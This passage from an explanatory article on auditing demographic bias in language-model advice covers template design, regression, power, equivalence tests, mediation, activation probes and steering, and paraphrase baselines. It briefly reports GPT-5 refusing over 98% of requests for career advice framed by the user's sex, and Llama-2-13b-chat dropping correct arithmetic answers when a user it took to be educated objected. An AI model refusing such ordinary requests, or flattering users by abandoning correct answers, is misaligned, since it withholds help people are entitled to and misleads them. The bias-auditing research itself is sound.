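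Each attribute needs at least two values, since the remaining gap may differ between them. Every value must also be plausible for every group. "I earn $45,000" and "I earn $140,000" both work for men and women. "I have worked for 30 years" works for a user of 60 but not for one of 25, so it is a poor choice for an audit of age. Vague values such as "a good salary" are also risky because the model might infer different amounts for different groups.

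The researcher then writes a set of templates, different wordings of the request, each with a slot for the cue and a slot for the attribute. Each template has a version that leaves the attribute out and a version for each stated value. Asking for a single number, such as a salary or a percentage, makes the answers easy to compare, though it may miss differences that would appear in a longer reply.

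Every template should appear with every combination of cue and stated value, because an unbalanced design can produce a false effect. This happened in a study by Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five models about job, loan and medical triage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. In a side experiment on prompt wording, their schedule accidentally tied names to applications, and Black names ended up on weaker ones. One rewording appeared to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the effect shrank to 0.01 when the team compared ratings of the same applications.

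Signaling each group in several ways also helps. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compares several cues for the same groups and finds that they lead to inconsistent conclusions. An attribute that accounts for the gap between users who say "I am a man" and "I am a woman" may not account for the gap between users named "James" and "Emily".

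The researcher runs every version many times in separate conversations, at the randomness setting that users encounter. At the lowest setting, a model gives nearly the same answer each time, so repeated runs add little and the variation has to come from the templates. The researcher also needs to count refusals, because if a model refuses low-income women more often than low-income men, comparing only the answers it does give could hide a difference.

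### The regression

A single regression can estimate everything in the table. Let W be 1 for "woman" and 0 for "man", H be 1 if the prompt states a higher income, and L be 1 if it states a low one. Prompts that don't state an income have H = L = 0.

Y = β₀ + β₁W + β₂H + β₃L + β₄WH + β₅WL + error

In the equity example, the original gap is β₁ = −13. Stating a higher income adds β₄ = 9 to the gap, so the remaining gap is β₁ + β₄ = −4. Stating a low income adds β₅ = 3, so the remaining gap is β₁ + β₅ = −10. The eliminated effects are the interaction coefficients β₄ and β₅ with their signs reversed. β₂ and β₃ (4 and −16) are the effects of stating each income on the advice to men. For yes-or-no advice, an ordinary linear regression on answers coded 0 and 1 gives the same quantities in percentage points and avoids the problem with odds ratios.

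The standard errors should be clustered by template, which allows for the fact that answers to the same template can resemble one another. A hundred answers to one wording therefore provide less evidence about how the model advises women than a hundred independent answers would. If names provide the cue, the analysis should also allow for the names being a small sample from a larger set. Vohra and Ravikiran used 40 names and let the average answer vary by name as well as by application.

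### How many answers it takes

Audits of this kind need more data than a simple comparison. The usual formula for the number of answers in each cell (each combination of cue and stated value) is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / d²

where σ is the standard deviation of the answers and d is the gap the researcher wants to detect. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size (80% power). If answers to the same version vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 174 answers per cell.

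Detecting a 3-point change in the gap takes twice as many answers, about 348 per cell, because the change is a difference between two gaps, each with its own sampling error. With two cues and three versions (unstated, high and low), that comes to 2,088 answers for one attribute and one model. Testing four attributes one at a time would take 18 cells and 6,264 answers if they shared the unstated prompts.

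These numbers rise quickly for smaller gaps. Detecting a gap of 1.8 points, the size that Foltyn and Olsson found in investment advice, would take about 485 answers per cell with the same standard deviation. Detecting that the gap had halved would take nearly 3,900 per cell, so an audit that can detect a gap will often have far too few answers to explain it.

The formula also assumes that every template has the same underlying gap. If the gap instead varies between templates with a standard deviation of 3 points, detecting an average gap of 3 points would take roughly 236 answers per cell with 30 templates and about 810 with 10. With 7 or fewer templates, no number of answers would be enough. Writing more templates therefore usually helps more than running the same ones again.

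Researchers can test the whole procedure by planting a gap of known size and checking whether the analysis finds it. Vohra and Ravikiran did this with their triage rankings. The analysis estimated a planted gap of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. They reported this alongside their results, so readers can see which gaps were too small for the study to detect reliably.

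### Why "not significant" does not mean zero

Claiming that income explains a gap requires testing how much the gap changes when income is stated. The easiest mistake is to make that claim because the gap is significant without the stated income and not significant with it. Suppose an audit with 174 answers per cell finds a gap of −3 points when income is unstated (p = 0.005) and −1.5 when it is stated (p = 0.16). The second gap could easily be zero, but it could also be −3. Testing the change of 1.5 points gives p = 0.32, so the data are consistent with income explaining the entire gap or none of it.

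An equivalence test is better suited to showing that a gap has gone. The researcher chooses a margin in advance, the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and tests whether the data rule out larger gaps in either direction. At the 5% level, this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin. With a margin of 2 points, an interval from −1.3 to 1.7 would be evidence that the gap is negligible, while an interval from −4 to 3 would be inconclusive, although both include zero. Narrower margins require more answers, and showing that a gap is smaller than 1 point in either direction takes about 1,700 per cell, even if the true gap is zero.

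Vohra and Ravikiran tested for equivalence using margins taken from the disparities reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. In hiring, the models rated applicants with Black names 0.047 points higher than applicants with White names (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.092). The interval just excludes zero, so the gap may well exist. But it is probably smaller than the disparity in the earlier study, because the equivalence test ruled out a difference as large as the margin of 0.090 (p = 0.029).

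When the models instead ranked four job applicants, the first estimate was 0.03 positions, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.20. This was inconclusive because the interval extended beyond the equivalence margin of 0.067. The team then collected 12,000 more rankings of individual applicants, which narrowed the interval to between −0.044 and 0.060 and passed the equivalence test (p = 0.013). They disclosed that they decided to collect the extra data after seeing the first estimate, which weakens the result slightly. They did not extend the lending and triage rankings, where a penalty of the published size has been neither detected nor ruled out.

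### Reading the results

**The gap vanishes at every stated value.** This is the clearest result the design can give. Suppose the model recommends 80 to everyone who states a higher income and 60 to everyone who states a low one, but recommends 76 to men and 70 to women when no income is stated. If stating an income removes the gap in each prompt as well as on average, and the model treats stated and inferred incomes alike, the whole 6-point gap comes from the model inferring low incomes more often for women. The eliminated effect then equals the indirect effect. Individual prompts need checking because a gap that favours women in some templates and men in others can also average zero.

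*Testing Mechanisms* (2024) offers another way to test whether a mediator accounts for an entire effect, without establishing how the mediator affects the outcome. The method can also put a lower limit on the share of cases in which the treatment changes the outcome but not the mediator. But like most such methods, it needs data on the mediator.

**The gap can vanish at one income and remain at another.** Suppose that higher-income women and men both get 80, but that low-income women get 50 and low-income men get 60. If the model infers a low income for half of women and a fifth of men, the gap without a stated income is −11. A researcher who stated only the higher income would see no gap and might wrongly conclude that it ran entirely through income. Two of the 11 points are a natural direct effect, from the fifth of prompts in which the model would infer a low income for a man and would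 treat a woman with the same income worse. Measuring the gap at both incomes also identifies the users who would still face one after giving their income, in this case those who earn little.

If the gap persists, the attribute may have nothing to do with it, or the model may have ignored or discounted the statement. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen show that if a statement only partly changes what people believe, the eliminated effect will generally be too small. The regression provides a rough check on whether the model used the statement. If users who state $140,000 get very different advice from users who state $45,000, the model has used the information. If they get the same advice, either the model didn't use the statement or income doesn't matter to this kind of advice, and the audit can't be used to distinguish the two.

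An indirect effect and an interaction can also cancel each other out. In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to choose between invented candidates for mayor, with and without party labels, and had a separate group guess the candidates' parties. They estimated large indirect effects of race through party, which helped non-White candidates among Democrats and hurt them among Republicans. But across the attributes they studied, the eliminated effect did not always correspond to an indirect effect. Estimating indirect effects requires stronger assumptions than estimating the eliminated effect, but the mismatch is a good reason not to treat an unchanged gap as proof that no inference took place.

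If none of these explanations fits, the researcher can state several attributes together. A gap that remains after the prompt states income, experience and caring responsibilities is harder to attribute to a guess about the user, although some unlisted attribute could always be responsible. However, Aklin and colleagues cite evidence that effects in survey experiments tend to shrink as profiles include more attributes, so a long list might narrow the gap only because the cue makes up less of the prompt.

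The gap can grow when the variable is stated. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen found this when they repeated the survey about military strikes with 1,247 respondents in 2016. Americans were less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy, and the difference more than doubled when the description added that the country wanted nuclear weapons for a regional conflict. This may be because respondents who read only about a hostile autocracy imagined a country like North Korea, a greater threat than the one in the added sentence. If a severe threat makes people care less about whether a country is democratic, stating a milder one would widen the difference.

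Stating an attribute might also widen a gap if the model's inference about that attribute had been hiding part of it. For example, a model might raise its figures for women to make up for underpayment, the reason o3 gave in the Birchtree post. Telling the model that the employer pays men and women equally would remove that adjustment and expose any lower figure it associates with women. An auditor who tested only attributes expected to shrink the gap would miss this. Such an adjustment could also hide a gap completely, so it is worth running the stated versions even when the original prompts show no gap.

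## The case for measuring what the model infers

Stating a user's income can shrink a gap even if the model had inferred the same incomes for women and men. To show that a gap runs through an inference, researchers therefore need to measure what the model infers under each cue, then change the inference while leaving the cue alone, and see whether the advice changes.

Mediation requires that the cue change the inference and that the inference change the advice. In the invented equity example, the natural indirect effect of −7.8 points was the product of the strengths of these two links. If either link were missing, the effect would be zero.

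### Asking the model what it guessed

The simplest way to observe an inference is to ask the model for it. *What gives you away*, a LessWrong forum post about how models form impressions of their users, tried this in 2026 with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The blogger played two users over several turns without stating either one's income. One talked about Aspen and boarding school, the other about double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both then asked the same salary question, and the blogger asked what income the model thought the user had only afterwards.

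Gemini estimated the first user's income at $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at around $85,000. Its salary advice was about $147,500 for the first and $145,000 for the second. The inferred incomes therefore differed roughly tenfold, while the advice differed by about 2%. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 refused to estimate an income but mentioned "Aspen" and "boarding school" as clues.

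In that test, the first link was strong and the second was nearly absent. In another test, the first link was missing. When the blogger asked for stories about characters with particular names, the models gave José an income of about $42,000 and Wei an income of about $111,000. But when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both. The models didn't apply their associations with the names to the users, so asking a model about fictional people is a poor way to find out what it infers about real ones.

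Book and travel suggestions did follow inferred traits. The models recommended more romance when a request for a book was cheerful and included an emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. When asked afterwards, the models described the cheerful user as probably a woman. They also gave more travel advice about safety and wellness to users who seemed feminine, and more about surfing and nightlife to users who seemed masculine. The blogger suspects that developers have trained the models not to use such traits where this would look like discrimination, but not where it would look like personalisation. A simpler explanation is that a salary depends mainly on the job, while a book recommendation depends almost entirely on the reader.

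These were small, informal experiments. The blogger did not say how many runs the salary comparison used, and the two users differed in everything they had said rather than in a single cue. As the blogger acknowledges, an emoji may suggest a playful mood as well as a woman. A bigger problem is that the income question came after the salary advice. Gemini may have estimated the user's income only when asked, in which case the estimate could not have affected the advice. Asking about income first would not solve this, because the question might prompt Gemini to make a guess and then use it.

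The wording of the question matters too. In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) gave 18 models 212 questions with no demographic clues, such as "What should I know before going on a cruise?", and asked them to infer the writer's sex, race, income level, location and education. GPT-4.1 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 chose a group for nearly every question, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Qwen2.5-72B guessed education for over 95% of the questions but seldom guessed sex or race. Across the models, the guesses leaned heavily towards male, White, high-income, urban and well-educated users.

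But the prompt gave the models two options for each attribute, neither of them "unknown", and told them to choose the best one. A high rate may therefore show that a model follows instructions, not that it makes such guesses when someone simply asks about cruises. The rates fell sharply when the team told models to answer "unknown" when there were no clear clues.

Panda and colleagues also looked for the second link in three of the models. They compared the ordinary answer to each question with the answers the model gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the version for the sex the model had guessed. On questions that GPT-4.1 Mini attributed to men, for example, the average distance was 0.93 from the male version and 0.96 from the female one. The guess may have shaped the answer, or the topic may have shaped both. A question about cybersecurity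 might make a model guess "male" and also write technically. If the model writes more technically for men, that answer will resemble the male version.

Models can also infer a user's attributes without disclosing them. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) found that some models would not state a user's age, sex or race even when the user had mentioned it earlier and the model's internal state still contained the information.

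### Reading the guess from the model's activations

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers use a linear probe to find out whether these numbers contain a guess about the user. They record the activations for prompts such as "I'm a woman" and "I'm a man", and find the weighted sum that best separates the two groups. They then apply the same weights to prompts that don't state the user's sex.

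*Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) trained probes on four models using 2,500 prompts in which users gave their sex and race and said whether they were rich or poor. The probes also worked on indirect cues. In Magistral 24B, the probe for sex scored 0.989 at separating common male and female first names, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When users mentioned only their occupation, the class probe's reading rose with the occupation's actual wages (rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 in the three largest models). This is good evidence for the first link, since something like a guess about income appears in the model once the user mentions a job.

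Their evidence on advice is less direct. GPT-5 refused more than 98% of requests for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman". But when its stored notes about the user included a sport, it chose the stereotypically male job from a pair 82.7% of the time for sports associated with men and 62.5% for sports associated with women. Nobody outside OpenAI can read GPT-5's activations, so the team could not check whether the model inferred the user's sex from the sport and based its advice on that. A model might instead recommend a more physical job to a boxer of either sex. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti acknowledge that they have not shown causation at every step from training data to advice.

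Short artificial prompts may also exaggerate how much models infer in ordinary use. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti et al., 2026) added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to more than 34,000 conversations that people had held with chatbots for research projects. Where salary advice differed significantly between demographic groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by only $342 on average and $883 at most. Individual conversations could change the recommended salary by as much as $20,000. The probes performed better than chance but still poorly. When the team asked Kimi K2.6 to guess seven attributes, it did better than always guessing the most common group on only two, sex and English proficiency.

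The topic of the conversation predicted the advice much better than the user's demographic group did. Talking about luxury travel raised the recommended salary, for instance, and talking about a job search lowered it. Younger people discuss job searches more, which helps explain why they were told to ask for slightly less. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that demographic inference is not the main cause of the differences. That seems right for the attributes they tested, but they did not test income. A model that inferred wealth from talk of luxury travel and therefore suggested a higher salary would produce the same pattern.

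### Changing the guess by steering

A probe can show that the activations contain information about a user, but not that the model uses it. Steering tests this by changing the activations while the model runs. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, applied steering to the model's inference about the user's expertise.

They wrote one set of sentences for experts ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and another for novices ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic"). They recorded the activations for both sets at one layer and subtracted the novice average from the expert average. The result is a difference-in-means steering vector:

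e = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

Here, h⁺ stands for the activations for an expert sentence and h⁻ for those for a novice one. A prompt's expertise score measures how far its own activations, h, extend in the direction of e, where ‖e‖ is the length of the vector:

E = (h · e) / ‖e‖

Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations:

h′ = h + αe

This example uses activations with two numbers, though real ones contain thousands. If the expert sentences average (5, 6) and the novice sentences average (2, 2), then e is (3, 4) and its length is 5. A prompt with activations of (4, 3) has a score of (4 × 3 + 3 × 4) / 5 = 4.8. Steering it with α = 1 changes the activations to (7, 7) and raises the score to 9.8.

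Fuentes and Mueller used three small open models, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They asked 100 work-related questions for each of 20 occupations and added a sentence such as "For reference, I'm a woman." They measured the reading level of each answer, calculated from sentence length and word difficulty. Steering towards expertise generally produced more complex answers, and steering away from it produced simpler ones.

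The demographic labels also changed the expertise score. Gemma-2-2B gave higher scores to White and Black users than to Hispanic and Asian users, while Gemma-2-9B gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. But the reading level of the answers hardly varied with race or sex. The clearest gap was by income, with simpler answers for users who said they had a low income.

The team then added a relevant occupation, as in "I'm a woman, and I'm a developer". In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, this typically raised the expertise scores and brought the groups closer together. In Gemma-2-9B, it often did the opposite. Gaps in reading level generally narrowed.

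Reading the activations could also help when users who state very different incomes get the same advice. An audit of the advice alone can't show whether the model ignored the stated incomes. If the activations change with the stated income, it is less likely that the model ignored it. This check is worth making because stereotyped interests could override a user's stated gender in all the models that Neplenbroek and colleagues tested in 2025.

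Fuentes and Mueller also had the models decide whether to hire candidates for an IT job, using 111 résumés with names that signalled race and sex. The table shows the share of candidates each model accepted.

| Model | Steered away from expertise | No steering | Steered towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |

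Without steering, hiring rates did not differ significantly by race or sex, so there was no gap to explain. Fuentes and Mueller write that the internal signals still differed between groups in this task, but they report in their appendix that expertise scores did not differ significantly. The hiring experiment supports the second link but not the first.

Even the second link calls for some caution. The reading-level experiment used an α of at least 5 in either direction, which means adding or subtracting at least five times the average difference between an expert sentence and a novice one. A word such as "woman" probably changes the activations far less. Llama-3-8B also tended to give higher expertise scores to the candidates it rejected than to those it hired, even though steering the score upwards made it hire more. Steering can therefore show that a representation can change a decision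 without showing that the model normally relies on it.

The same caution applies to the LessWrong blogger's steering experiments, in which three small models raised their salary recommendations by 141% when steered towards a higher socioeconomic status. This doesn't contradict the 2% difference in Gemini's advice, since the models were different and the blogger changed their activations directly. Inferred traits can affect more than recommendations. According to *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you're educated*, a blog post about Llama-2-13b-chat, the model almost always gave up a correct arithmetic answer when a user it took to be educated objected, but usually kept it when it took the user to be uneducated.

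### Giving one user the inference made for another

To measure an indirect effect, a researcher needs Y(woman, M(man)), the advice the model would give a woman if it inferred the income it would infer for a man. Prompts alone cannot produce this advice, but a researcher with access to the model's activations can run the prompt with "man", save the activations that represent inferred income, and insert them into a run with "woman".

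*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) introduced this kind of analysis to the study of gender bias in language models, mainly using GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The team replaced a profession such as "nurse" with "man" and measured how much of the change in GPT-2's predictions passed through individual neurons and attention heads, the components that carry information between words. Larger models showed larger effects. *Gender Bias in Transformer Models* (2023), a survey, reports that the effects were concentrated in a small part of the network. Because the mediators in this work were parts of the network rather than guesses about a user, the results show where gender information travels but not what the model concludes from it.

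The blogger's earlier post applies a similar idea to a user trait, in one example. A user asked Llama-3.2-3B how to stay calm during turbulence on a nine-hour flight. Adding one emoji changed the probe's reading from male to female, and the answer focused more on anxiety and reassurance. When the blogger kept the emoji but steered the reading back to male, that emphasis disappeared. This is close to the comparison that mediation requires, because the cue stayed the same and only the activations changed.

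Still, the probe may not have measured exactly what the model inferred about the user's sex. It classified a neutral message as male with 94% confidence, and adding "as a mum of three" only lowered this to about 50%. Across the blogger's test messages, adding an emoji flipped the mood classification in half the cases and the sex classification in 15%. If the directions for "female" and "anxious" overlap in the activations, steering towards "male" could have removed an inference about the user's mood.

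### Why steering may change more than one concept

Fuentes and Mueller also built vectors for qualities other than expertise, including leadership, adaptability and collaboration, and found that most pointed in a direction similar to that of the expertise vector. Steering Llama-3-8B away from collaboration lowered its hiring rate from 95.3% to 85.4%, and steering it away from adaptability lowered the rate to 88.5%. The changes in hiring may therefore reflect a general impression of a good employee more than expertise.

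Race is similarly hard to isolate. Hu, Li and Gao (2026), in *Tracing the Latent Threads*, found that the neurons most closely associated with race and ethnicity often also represented countries, languages, surnames or historical associations. They asked three models to infer patients' race from clinical notes that gave only indirect clues, such as needing an interpreter. Llama-3.1-8B labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian.

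In Llama, the neurons linked to indirect clues about Asian patients were more active during these errors than those linked to explicit labels such as "Asian". But changing the explicit-label neurons corrected more of the errors. Hu and colleagues suggest that several parts of the network can support an indirect clue, so when researchers change one part, others compensate. Strong activity is therefore a poor guide to influence, and a small effect from changing neurons does not prove that an inference is unimportant.

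A steering vector for "income" could change the model's impression of the user's education or region as well, which would exaggerate the effect of income. It could also miss part of how the model represents income, which would understate the effect. An auditor could detect some of the overlap between traits by comparing the vector with those for related traits and checking which other probe readings change.

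### Both links without an indirect effect

Even if a researcher overcomes these difficulties and shows that both links hold on average, the indirect effect could be zero, because the two links may be strongest in different prompts.

*Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms* (Blackwell, Ma and Opacic, 2024) makes this argument about political science. In its review of papers from that field, roughly 40% of those that tested a mechanism did so only by checking whether the treatment changed the mediator. The paper uses "mechanism compliers" for cases in which the mediator changes in the expected direction and "mechanism defiers" for cases in which it changes in the opposite direction.

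Suppose that replacing "man" with "woman" changes the inferred income from higher to low in 50% of prompts and from low to higher in 20%, and that the model infers a higher income for both in the rest. As in the original equity example, it infers a low income for 20% of men and 50% of women. Now suppose that a low income reduces the recommendation by 10 points among the compliers and 25 points among the defiers. The indirect effect is:

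0.5 × (−10) − 0.2 × (−25) = 0

The cue changes the inference on average, and a low income lowers the recommendation in both groups, yet the average indirect effect is zero. The average indirect effect can also be nonzero when the cue doesn't change the inference on average. For example, if compliers and defiers each make up 20% of prompts, the cue has no average effect on inferred income. But if a low income reduces the recommendation by 30 points among compliers and 10 among defiers, the average indirect effect is −4 points.

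Blackwell and colleagues show that an unchanged average in the mediator can rule out an indirect effect if there are no defiers. Even then, a changed average cannot establish one, because the mediator might not affect the outcome in the cases where it changed. Political scientists can rarely confirm that there are no defiers, but an auditor can run every prompt with both cues, read the inferred income each time and count the prompts in which it rises or falls. Swapping the activations in each prompt then shows whether the change affects the answer. The objection is therefore much less serious when researchers can read a model's activations accurately. Outside researchers cannot run this test on GPT-5.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, because they can see only the answers.

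### Associations that do not reach the advice

Researchers disagree about how to interpret an association that appears in a model's activations but has no visible effect. Fuentes and Mueller regard it as a risk. They argue that tests of a model's answers underestimate bias, and that hostile prompts or further training could bring out associations that earlier training had only suppressed. Their steering results make this plausible, but they present it as a theoretical possibility and did not test whether an ordinary prompt or more training would do it.

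Hu and colleagues write that such representations are "not inherently problematic" and that the bias lies in how a model uses them. A model could hardly discuss discrimination or write a believable character without associating groups with circumstances. Panda and colleagues, by contrast, think a model is already at fault when it guesses a user's race or sex from a neutral question, partly because other systems might store the guess and act on it later.

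Researchers trying to explain a particular gap can set aside an association that does not affect the advice, since the second link is missing. But this applies only to the advice they measured. The LessWrong experiments suggest that a trait with little influence on a salary figure can still influence a holiday recommendation. Reading level is also a narrow measure of an answer, since a model could tell a man to apply for a promotion and a woman to wait a year in equally difficult sentences.

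## The case against trusting a changed demographic cue

Stating an attribute and reading a model's guesses are both ways to explain a gap that is assumed to be an effect of the user's sex, race or age. Some researchers doubt that assumption. If a model answers "I am a man" and "I am a woman" differently only because almost any change of wording alters its answers, there is no demographic effect to divide into direct and indirect parts.

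### Every edit also changes the wording

*Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model that changes its answers after a gender swap can look biased even when it changes almost as many after a simple rewording. The team used 919 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions, each describing a patient whose sex should not affect the diagnosis. They swapped every gendered word, so that "he" became "she" and "male" became "female". For comparison, they also reworded part of each question without changing its meaning. A small version of the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers after the gender swap and 14.1% after the rewording, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.27). A larger version changed 7.4% after the gender swap and 6.0% after the rewording, a small but statistically significant difference (p = 0.04).

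In causal inference, treatment-variation irrelevance is the condition that every version of a treatment has the same effect. A trial of exercise violates it if some participants run, others swim, and the two affect blood pressure differently. "The effect of exercise" then has no single value. An auditor can likewise make a patient female by changing the pronouns, adding the line "Sex: female" or choosing a different name. If Yᵥ(woman) is the advice when wording v conveys the cue, the condition is:

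Yᵥ(woman) = Yᵥ′(woman) for any two wordings v and v′

The mediation formulas use Y(woman) as if there were only one way to write the demographic cue. If different wordings of the cue lead to different advice, the total, direct and indirect effects also depend on the wording.

Yang and colleagues list three responses from the causal inference literature. Researchers can specify the treatment so precisely that the remaining variation doesn't matter, show that the effect is stable across versions of the treatment, or estimate a meaningful average over those versions. Yang and colleagues use a form of the third, checking whether a demographic edit has a larger effect than an ordinary rewording.

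### The paraphrase baseline

The effect of rewording depends on how much of the prompt changes. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens (words or parts of words) in a set of medical prompts, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers about whether patients could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. A fair baseline therefore has to match the size of the demographic edit. The team had GPT-5.2 write a separate paraphrase for each edit, with up to 50 attempts to bring the share of tokens changed within half a percentage point of the edit's share. In one case, the gender swap changed one token out of 58, and the matching paraphrase replaced "somewhat" with "fairly".

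For each prompt, they then calculated:

Δ = d(original, swapped) − d(original, paraphrased)

The function d measures the distance between two sets of answer probabilities. One such measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is 0 if the two sets are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for the original prompt, 85% after the gender swap and 92% after the paraphrase. The distances from the original are 0.021 and 0.003, so Δ is 0.018. A one-sided paired t-test checks whether Δ is above zero on average. Because the test compares the two edits within each prompt, a few prompts where any edit changes the answer cannot create a false effect.

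Yang and colleagues applied this test to MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark of 100 patient descriptions. Its creators had reported that a patient's gender and writing style influenced language models' treatment decisions more than those of human experts. Yang and colleagues tested two Llama models with four edits: swapping gender, removing it, adding uncertain phrases such as "I think", and adding "colorful" language such as exclamations and "very". They ran 120 tests, covering three medical questions and five measures of change for each model and edit. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests. All five involved colorful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender.

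The test can detect a large effect. When the team asked "Is this patient male?", swapping the gendered words changed 87% of the smaller model's answers and 96% of the larger one's. But 100 descriptions are too few to rule out a modest effect of gender on treatment, and the team did not test for equivalence.

Running the same prompt many times does not replace a paraphrase baseline. Of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, 14 produced larger changes than repeated runs of the original prompt, but only 2 of those 14 significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline on any measure. The two tests used different statistics, so the baseline may not account for the whole drop from 14 to 2. The Denver salary audit compared 30 runs of each version of its prompt. Those runs can show that a difference between two versions exceeds random variation in the answers, but not that it exceeds what an ordinary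 rewording would produce.

### Why direction matters

A flip rate counts changes in both directions, unlike a demographic gap, which is an average difference in one direction. In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions about whether a user should invest.

| Edit | Changed from yes to no | Changed from no to yes | Flip rate | Change in share of yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
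| Paraphrase | 7 | 7 | 14% | 0 points |
| "Man" to "woman" | 13 | 2 | 15% | −11 points |

The flip rates are almost the same, but only the gender swap creates a gap. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. Sensitivity to wording can therefore explain a gap only if the wording tends to move answers in one direction.

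Flip rates also miss shifts in probability that leave the answer the same, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The Jensen–Shannon divergence detects that shift but doesn't show whether the probability rose or fell. Regression can measure both the size and the direction of a change.

Yang and colleagues found a directional effect in Bias-in-Bios, a dataset of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether the subjects of 4,472 biographies were professors or nurses, then swapped the gendered words. In the larger model, this changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did. They also fitted the regression:

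change in log-odds of "professor" = β × d + error

The change is the difference in log-odds between the gender-swapped biography and its paraphrase, and d is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male. The estimate of β was about −0.5 in both models. If a model gave "professor" and "nurse" equal probability for a biography, a swap to female would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%. Few answers flipped because the models gave one occupation nearly all the probability for most biographies. The log-odds had a standard deviation of 15 to 20, much larger than the shift of 0.5.

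Swapping in both directions also removes any effect that editing has regardless of gender. Suppose any gender swap raises the log-odds by 0.3, and the gender change itself lowers them by 0.5 for biographies changed to female and raises them by 0.5 for those changed to male. The total shifts would be −0.2 and +0.8. Half the difference between them is −0.5, so the 0.3 cancels out. Most advice audits avoid the problem in a similar way, because they insert "man" or "woman" into the same slot and neither version is an edit of the other.

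The team also reran DiscrimEval, a 2023 benchmark of high-stakes yes-or-no decisions, on the two Llama models. Describing a person as Black instead of White raised the larger model's log-odds of "yes" by an average of 1.00, but neither this nor any of the other 13 demographic contrasts significantly exceeded the paraphrase baseline. This result is weak evidence that the average shift of 1.00 was an accident of wording, because all the measures in the comparison ignored direction. A paraphrase that raised half the log-odds by 1 and lowered the other half by 1 would match the demographic edit in size without creating a gap.

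However, paraphrasing can also shift answers in a consistent direction. The team repeated an experiment in which GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, was used to decide whether to give pain medication to patients of different races and sexes. The average probability of refusal differed significantly between the groups in five of 28 pairs. For four of those five, a matched paraphrase also changed the average significantly. So although a consistent direction is stronger evidence than a flip rate, it still needs to be compared with a paraphrase baseline.

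The salary gaps that Born and colleagues found are harder to dismiss as sensitivity to wording, because all four models recommended higher salaries to men across a large set of queries. But a consistent gap between "James" and "Emily" could still come from something the names convey besides sex.

### When cues for the same group disagree

Construct validity is the extent to which a measure captures what researchers intend it to measure. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Probing of Large Language Models Lacks Construct Validity*, tested whether different cues for the same group lead to the same conclusion. (They later renamed the paper *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*.)

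They started with 501 requests for health, salary and legal advice from the collection that Kearney, Binns and Gal had compiled. Varying details such as the city and the wording of the question gave 14,440 requests, and adding the cues brought the total to 14.8 million prompts. The team gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo2 7B and GPT-5.2, with four kinds of cue:

- a note in the model's memory giving the user's first name
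- a note stating the user's race, sex or both
- an earlier conversation between a person from the group and a chatbot
- a translation of the request into African American Vernacular English, used only for race

For each request, the team measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given without a cue. They then correlated the shifts produced by different cues for the same race. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of shifts rose and fell together perfectly.

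| Cues compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Names from different lists | 0.99 |
| Earlier conversations from different datasets | 0.92 |
| Names and explicit labels | 0.84 |
| Earlier conversations and other cues | about 0.7 |
| Dialect and other cues | 0.49 |

The same kind of cue had very similar effects for Black and White users (correlation 0.98), while different kinds of cue for the same race had less similar effects (0.66). Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals race matters more than which race it signals. But a constant difference between the groups doesn't affect the correlation. If a model told every Black user to request $1,000 less than the matching White user, the correlation would be perfect despite the $1,000 gap.

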